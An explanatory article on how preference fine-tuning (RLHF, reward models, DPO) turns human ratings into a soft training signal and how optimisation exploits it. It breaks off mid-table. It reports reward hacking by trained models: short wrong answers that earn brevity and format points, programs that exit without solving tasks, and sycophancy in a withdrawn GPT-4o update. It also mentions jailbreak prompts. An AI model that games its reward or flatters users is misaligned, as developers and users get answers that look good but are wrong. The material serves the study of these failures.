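# Preference fine-tuning as a soft signal: how optimisation exploits learned human ratings

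## How are human ratings turned into a training signal?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chat assistant. A developer shows people several answers that a language model has written to the same request, records which ones they prefer, and adjusts the model to write similar answers more often. The people who judge the answers are usually called raters, and they include both paid annotators and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. The best-known version of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT.

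People train models on human ratings because some goals are hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, though anyone can recognise one. Much of what people ask of a chatbot is similar. No program can check whether a condolence letter is good, but someone who reads two drafts can usually say which is better.

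### Before the first rating

Every such model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions into September 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training the same model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

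Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym, since both depart from the example text. The objective also trains the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Ratings let the developer mark a whole answer as better or worse, including answers that nobody would have thought to write as a demonstration.

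### From comparisons to a score

The fine-tuned model now writes several answers to each prompt, and raters choose among them. Developers mostly ask for choices rather than scores because people score inconsistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that raters struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while comparisons carried almost as much information. Their raters picked the best of four texts. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one reading of a prompt.

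Human choices are far too few to train on directly. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes per policy, using 5,000 human judgments for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for their hardest. So the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and answer.

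The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

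Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If a rater preferred A to B, the loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores A two points above B and about 2.13 when it scores A two points below, so training adjusts the model most for pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The formula implies that raters almost never err when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however wide the gap.

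The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the model's answers before optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the shift can even differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the predicted choices, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore give no common meaning to a score of 3 on a tax question and a score of 3 on a poem, and no score marks the threshold for an acceptable answer.

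### Training against the score

The next step is reinforcement learning, which here is a simple loop. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. InstructGPT went through this loop on 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters.

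The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. The developer keeps a second, frozen copy, the reference policy, and measures how far training has moved away from it. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. To compute the KL divergence, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the policy writes. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3 nats, and with the coefficient β at 0.1 the penalty takes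 0.3 points off that answer's score.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, penalising distance discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near the sort of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style. They expected the policy to drift into incoherence without it.

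β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Rafailov and colleagues set out a known result that shows how steep the rate can be: the policy that exactly maximises the objective gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the numbers so that they add up to one. Take two answers that the reference policy writes equally often, one of them a point higher in score. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore means strong optimisation pressure, the general term for how strongly training or selection favours high scores. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and the developer can stop them early.

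The developer can also repeat the whole cycle. Raters compare answers from the newest policy, and the developer fits a new reward model to the enlarged data. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, though most of their comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

### Other ways to use the ratings

A developer with a reward model can use best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. This method draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so every reply requires generating n answers. Optimisation pressure rises slowly with n. Gao and colleagues use the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which puts best-of-16 about 1.8 nats from the original model and best-of-1,000 about 5.9.

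Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. The formula for the optimal policy ties each score to a probability, so one can turn it round and write the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the comparison data and the two policies alone:

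−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

with y_w the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the first relative to the second, and moves further when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. The policy need not write any new answers during training, which makes DPO much cheaper to run. It still depends on the raters' choices, and on the assumption that Bradley-Terry describes them.

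Good comparisons are expensive to collect. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time to build their training set, and gave the raters written instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on each person's work. A chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply collects ratings from its users for almost nothing. But these users rate one answer at a time, with no alternative to compare it with and no instructions about what to reward.

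### The score and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality the developer wants that score to measure. In ordinary RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's output. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so researchers have to estimate it. Stiennon and colleagues did this by collecting new comparisons from human raters. Gao and colleagues wanted far more measurements than raters could supply, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller proxy models on its labels.

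Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it early, when they trained several summarising policies, each with a different β, against one reward model. With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries better than before. With heavier optimisation, the raters' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

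Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a policy proxy reward without serving the goal. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The learned reward had captured only part of the game. The trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. A policy can hack its reward in some answers while average quality is still improving, so a rising true reward does not rule out hacking.

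Human ratings are themselves an indirect measure of quality. Ziegler and colleagues used raters from the same company to train and evaluate their models. They called this "perilous" and warned that training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

### From Atari to one signal among several

Researchers had been training simple agents from human scores for years before Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared one- or two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. It took 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters, to make it continue book passages in a cheerful or vivid style.

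Stiennon and colleagues then trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and their results did much to make the case for ratings. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the method to requests of every kind, and raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, also 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with small changes in how it collected the data. DPO followed in 2023, but Lambert recalls that models trained with it didn't make an impression until late that year, after people discovered that it needed a lower learning rate.

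RLHF is now, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. The newest large piece is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic test, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Tülu 3, from late 2024, combined about a million preference pairs with a short run of this kind on some 10,000 prompts. By contrast, DeepSeek did most of the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 on checkable problems, and used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, to refine the result.

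Some developers skip preference training when every task has a checkable answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that automatic checks were chosen over RLHF to avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning, which it reserves for matters of "taste". Neither source offers a substitute for ratings in ordinary conversation, where there is usually nothing to check. For conversation, developers increasingly use another language model instead of a person to judge the answers.

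OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and says that the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. The withdrawn update had added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

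## Why is that signal soft rather than a rule?

A rule divides answers into allowed and forbidden. Preference fine-tuning only makes some answers more probable and others less, by an amount that depends on their scores and on β. The reason lies in the earlier formula for the optimal policy, which takes a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the training objective is a sum over every possible answer:

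Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The score r(y) is the same number as β log e^(r(y)/β), so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))

The denominator is the answer's reference probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β). Over all answers these products add up to some total Z rather than to one. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

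β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as updating a prior belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence.

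### Every answer keeps some probability

Suppose a model answers a certain request in one of three styles, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 2. The optimal policy then writes each style this often:

| Style | Score | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 48% | 33% | 9% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 31% | 27% | 12% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 22% | 40% | 79% |

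As β shrinks, style C comes to dominate the answers. Style B becomes slightly more common at first and then less common, even though it scores better than the model's usual style, because C's share grows much faster. Style A never disappears, and at β = 0.1 it would still appear about once in 80 million answers.

No finite score can reduce an answer's probability to zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. The reference policy doesn't give any answer zero probability either, because a language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary some probability.

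A penalty works the same way. If the developer takes 5 points off any answer that insults the user, the odds of an insult fall by a factor of about 148 at β = 1 (e^5), but only about 12 at β = 2 (e^2.5). If the reference policy insulted people in one answer out of ten and all answers otherwise scored alike, the new policy would produce about 750 insults per million answers at β = 1 and 9,000 at β = 2. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so it also preserves more of the reference policy's faults.

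Other rewards can also offset the penalty. If an insulting answer loses 5 points for the insult but gains 5 for being funny, it stays as likely as it was. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Optimal training makes an unwanted behaviour more common on a prompt exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average e^(r/β), under the reference policy, than the answers that don't.

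Korbak and colleagues contrast this with a filter. A developer who wants a dialogue system never to swear can multiply an answer's reference probability by 0 if it contains a swear word and by 1 if it doesn't, then rescale. Forbidding style C in the example would leave A at 67% and B at 33%, and C would stay at 0% however high its score. In practice, the developer can discard an unacceptable answer and draw another.

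Removing the KL penalty would not turn the scores into a rule of this kind. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, whatever its faults. Replacing KL with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help either, at least for anyone using DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that, within a broad family of measures, the ones that still allow DPO's shortcut are those whose optimal policies give every answer a non-zero probability.

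### A gain on one signal can pay for a loss on another

Developers usually add several signals together, and training uses only the total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one point each for accuracy, format and length. A correct answer in the wrong format and a well-formatted wrong answer both earn one point, so training treats them alike.

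They then trained models on mathematics with these three signals at equal weight. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy part fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers. Once these filled most of each batch, training had few correct answers left to reinforce.

During training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 56% to 38%, while its format score rose from 26% to 94%. With the same reward weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's accuracy started at only 8% and rose to 16%. So optimising a fixed weighted sum of rewards does not always reduce performance on the harder goal.

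In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with two signals, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding answers under 200 tokens. They asked a small model for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. The model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4 when trained on correctness alone, but answered 1 in eight tokens when trained on the sum of the two signals. In programming tasks with a reward for speed, some models wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

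They also prove a result for a simplified model with two signals. Suppose a policy can pursue an easy point that it always earns, or a hard point that it earns nine times in ten. If the two points count equally, training leads the policy to pursue the easy one every time, even if it began by favouring the hard one. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would keep the shift short of 100%, but the result still explains why the sum of two sensible signals can go wrong. *What Broke & Why* reports the same weakness in what it calls "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". That reward, for tool-using agents, added four points for good conduct to one for correctness, and the conduct points were often easier to earn.

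Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed at another. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was 58% under this scheme and 22% when the rewards for correctness and brevity were simply added. The answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. A short wrong answer now gets no more reward than a long wrong one, so brevity can't make up for an error, but wrong answers still have some probability.

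A stricter ordering of goals also has a drawback. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained separate specialist models for accuracy and reasoning quality, and for conciseness, then combined them in a fixed order of priority. Their method removes any correction towards a lower-priority goal that works against a higher-priority one. On mathematics benchmarks, the combined model kept all the measured gains in accuracy and reasoning, but only 47% of the gain in conciseness.

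These experiments mostly used tasks with a checkable answer. The same problem arises with scores learned from preferences, where no signal marks an answer as correct. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes training on one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Combining them in a weighted sum led to answers that were strong on one quality and weak on the other. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem with plain sums, where many slightly positive scores can hide one that is dangerously low.

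The 2024 paper's remedy is to pass each score through log σ before adding. This function flattens out for high scores and keeps falling for low ones. An answer with +3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has a plain total of 0, the same as an answer with 0 on both. After the transformation the totals are about −3.1 and −1.4, so the balanced answer scores higher. The penalty for a harmful answer is now larger, but still finite. At β = 1, the gap of 1.7 makes the lopsided answer about five and a half times less likely, relative to the balanced one, than it would be with plain addition.

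### DPO widens a gap

DPO aims at the same optimal policy, so everything above applies to it as well. It is also loose in its own way, because its loss depends only on how much the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown relative to the reference policy. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model now writes the preferred answer a tenth as often.

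Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked how often tuned models give the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the publicly available RLHF and DPO models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Length explains part of this, because long texts have low probabilities and raters tend to prefer longer answers. Adjusting for length raised the figures to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% expected by chance.

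Some of the shortfall would remain even after perfect training. Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy's ratio between the probabilities of two answers equals the reference policy's ratio multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If three raters in four prefer the first answer, the odds are 3. If the reference policy writes the second answer ten times as often as the first, perfect training at β = 1 still leaves the second about three times as likely. At β = 0.1 the factor is 3^10, or about 59,000, which makes the first answer about 5,900 times as likely as the second.

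Actual training stopped well short of that optimum. With perfect training at a moderate β, the four models on that dataset would have ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, without the adjustment for length. Chen and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

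The signal is soft because the loss can fall a long way before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, which is plausible for long texts, then at β = 0.1 the loss on that pair must drop from 0.69 to below 0.13 before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one.

Ranking accuracy would be a poor measure of quality, and Chen and colleagues don't propose it as one, because a model can write good answers that appear in no dataset. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's own answers rose together, but later that rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The low accuracy figures are better evidence for the narrower point that a developer cannot assume a model has absorbed the preferences it was trained on.

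Where the lost probability goes matters more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answers become less likely during training. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

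Their explanation starts from the vectors the network uses to represent words. Training pushes the model along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected word's. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction cancels most of what the two have in common, presumably including the sense of refusal. The remaining direction can point towards unrelated or even opposite words. For longer answers, the overlap between the network's internal representations of the two texts has a similar effect.

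Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused fairly often, so in more than 70% of the training pairs both answers were refusals. The training cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, yet the loss improved throughout.

Razin and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least alike in the network's representation, and refusal rates rose. Adding a term that directly rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. They point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary uses.

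Later work adds a possible cause and another drawback. In experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step of training on one pair moved both answers in the intended directions, but it also made other answers with a similar meaning more likely. With many pairs in the data, these side effects can work against each other. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have found that DPO weakens models' mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses will probably go to a wrong one.

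### Answers and requests that nobody rated

A DPO dataset typically holds two answers to each prompt, out of a practically unlimited number. Pipano and colleagues prove that DPO's loss can also be derived from a weaker objective, which penalises moving away from the reference policy only on the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, if some answer outside the data scores at least as high as those inside it, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every answer in the data to at most 37% of its reference value. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether the policy has stayed close to its starting point or moved its probability to answers that nobody has looked at.

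Their experiment is consistent with this explanation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but only 34.7% after four. Nearly all the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely over the next three. With a modified loss that used a different distance penalty, the win rate was still about 51% after four passes. Preferred summaries still became less likely, but by a smaller amount. The main test used only one model and one dataset.

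RLHF covers more answers because the reward model can score any answer the policy writes, but only if the policy writes it during training. A fault that appears once in a million answers would turn up about twice in the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues ran for each policy, so it would very rarely be penalised.

For requests unlike any in training, the developer has to rely on the network to generalise, which it does to some extent. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall about as much on unsafe prompts held back from training as on those used in it, so an unintended effect carried over just as an intended one might. A habit rewarded in one setting can also spread to quite different ones. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't help with such requests, since it needs a score for every prompt and answer.

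### Judgement and firm limits

Developers collect ratings, and use them as a soft signal, because people often can't write down what they want. A list of prohibitions doesn't cover situations its writers didn't foresee, and it gives the wrong result in some that they did. For example, a ban on swear words also blocks an accurate quotation from a novel. A score can weigh one consideration against another, and can rank a tactful answer above a clumsy one in a conversation nobody anticipated.

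Harms that no amount of helpfulness should offset need firm limits, because under a soft signal enough reward of another kind can always outweigh the penalty for causing them. Even rare faults matter, since a fault with a probability of one in a million will happen regularly in a service that handles many millions of requests.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the choice depends largely on whether anyone can write a reliable test for the fault. Li and colleagues could make brevity conditional on correctness because a program can check a sum. Nobody has a comparable test for flattery. A filter against it would need another learned score with a cut-off, and would enforce that score's mistakes as strictly as its correct judgements. Training under explicit constraints lies somewhere between a soft signal and a rule.

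A developer can also publish a norm as a firm rule and then teach it through the same soft process. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but they enter training as one reward consideration among several. The GPT-4o update still made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes a combination of changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

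OpenAI afterwards committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. That limit is firmer, because it applies to the finished model and a high score elsewhere is not supposed to offset a problem. But the limit depends on someone noticing the problem before release, and OpenAI had launched the update even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

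## Where do ratings and reward models go wrong?

A soft signal is a bigger problem when the scores behind it are unreliable, and errors can enter at several stages. Raters judge an answer by what they can see in the time they have. They also disagree, and the comparison data rarely records why. The reward model is then trained on a limited sample of their choices, and it can learn shortcuts that predict those choices but fail elsewhere.

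### Raters judge what they can see

Checking a fact takes longer than noticing a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much this affects ratings of language models' news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, and another gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less.

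They then varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Raters looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the three researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found errors in this share of answers:

| Tone of the answers | Raters | Researchers |
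|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters missed most of the errors and ranked the three tones incorrectly by number of errors, finding the fewest in the assertive answers, which had the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 answers across five styles of writing, and they don't claim to be unbiased judges. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

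Assertive answers also got slightly higher overall scores, and cautious ones got the lowest. Across all answers, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

Raters' general impression of an answer can also affect judgements that should be separate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. The raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request.

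Length is just as easy to see, and people prefer the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. The figure was 59.6% for pairs of technical answers ranked by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. This preference can be reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers until they became repetitive.

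Both studies date from 2023 and used much weaker models than today's, so their exact figures may no longer hold. The problem probably remains, because raters still need more time to check an answer than to form an impression of it. They also tend to like answers that agree with them, and there are some answers they cannot check.

### One score for people who disagree

Even careful raters can want different things. Suppose ten people compare two drafts of a wedding toast, A and B, and A includes a joke about the bride's stammer. Eight prefer A by one point on a scale of how much the toast pleases them. The other two, who also stammer, prefer B by 20 points. Averaged over all ten, A is 3.2 points worse than B.

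When eight out of ten raters prefer draft A to draft B, Bradley-Terry gives A a score about 1.4 points above B's, the natural logarithm of 8/2. The gap is the same whether the other two raters objected strongly to A or barely minded it, because a choice doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. If the reference policy writes both drafts equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes A four times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it writes A about a million times as often (4^10), so the draft the minority preferred practically disappears.

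In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

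A reward model trained on raters' choices between pairs of answers provably ranks the answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average share of the votes is 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so it averages 70% and scores highest. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which answers it is compared with. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about current training methods, and adds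 that every objective for learning from preferences is implicitly a rule for collective decisions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, given enough data, a reward model still ranks answers by their average value if raters' errors are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random carelessness is therefore less of a problem than a real division of opinion. But they also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. It is also unclear whether strong feelings should always count for more, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

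Hidden differences can also come from the instructions raters receive. In a dataset published by Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

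| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both halves of the data scored helpfulness nearly as accurately as the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. This happened even though each group of raters had followed its instruction, because the reward model could not distinguish choices made under one instruction from those made under the other.

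### Reward models learn shortcuts

A network trained on noisy comparisons can reduce its loss by learning any feature that correlates with the preferred answer, whether or not that feature is why raters preferred it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute much reward hacking to this combination of inconsistent ratings and networks that learn superficial features.

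Length bias is the best-studied example. The raters behind WebGPT preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on their choices favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Reinforcement learning against this model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the Stack Exchange data, 53% remained, so the effect varies a good deal with the task.

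They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the untrained model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons in place of people, and may have favoured length themselves. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways too.

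Singhal and colleagues explain the strong bias towards length by following individual comparisons through training. The reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. In most of the few where it became high, the longer answer was the preferred one, and nearly all the model's confident errors came from favouring the longer answer. On WebGPT, balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation with length. But accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On a third dataset, whose preferences came from a language model, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

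More recent reward models have weaknesses well beyond length. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test made up of 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a worse one that looks equally good. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law and compliance. For these, two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. The rest come from an existing test of general instruction-following.

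In the test, eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer on average 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their results differed widely between flaws. For six of the thirteen flaws, the table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the eight models.

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses which side has the burden of proof | 87% | 100% |
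| Fluent but factually wrong | 62% | 81% |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
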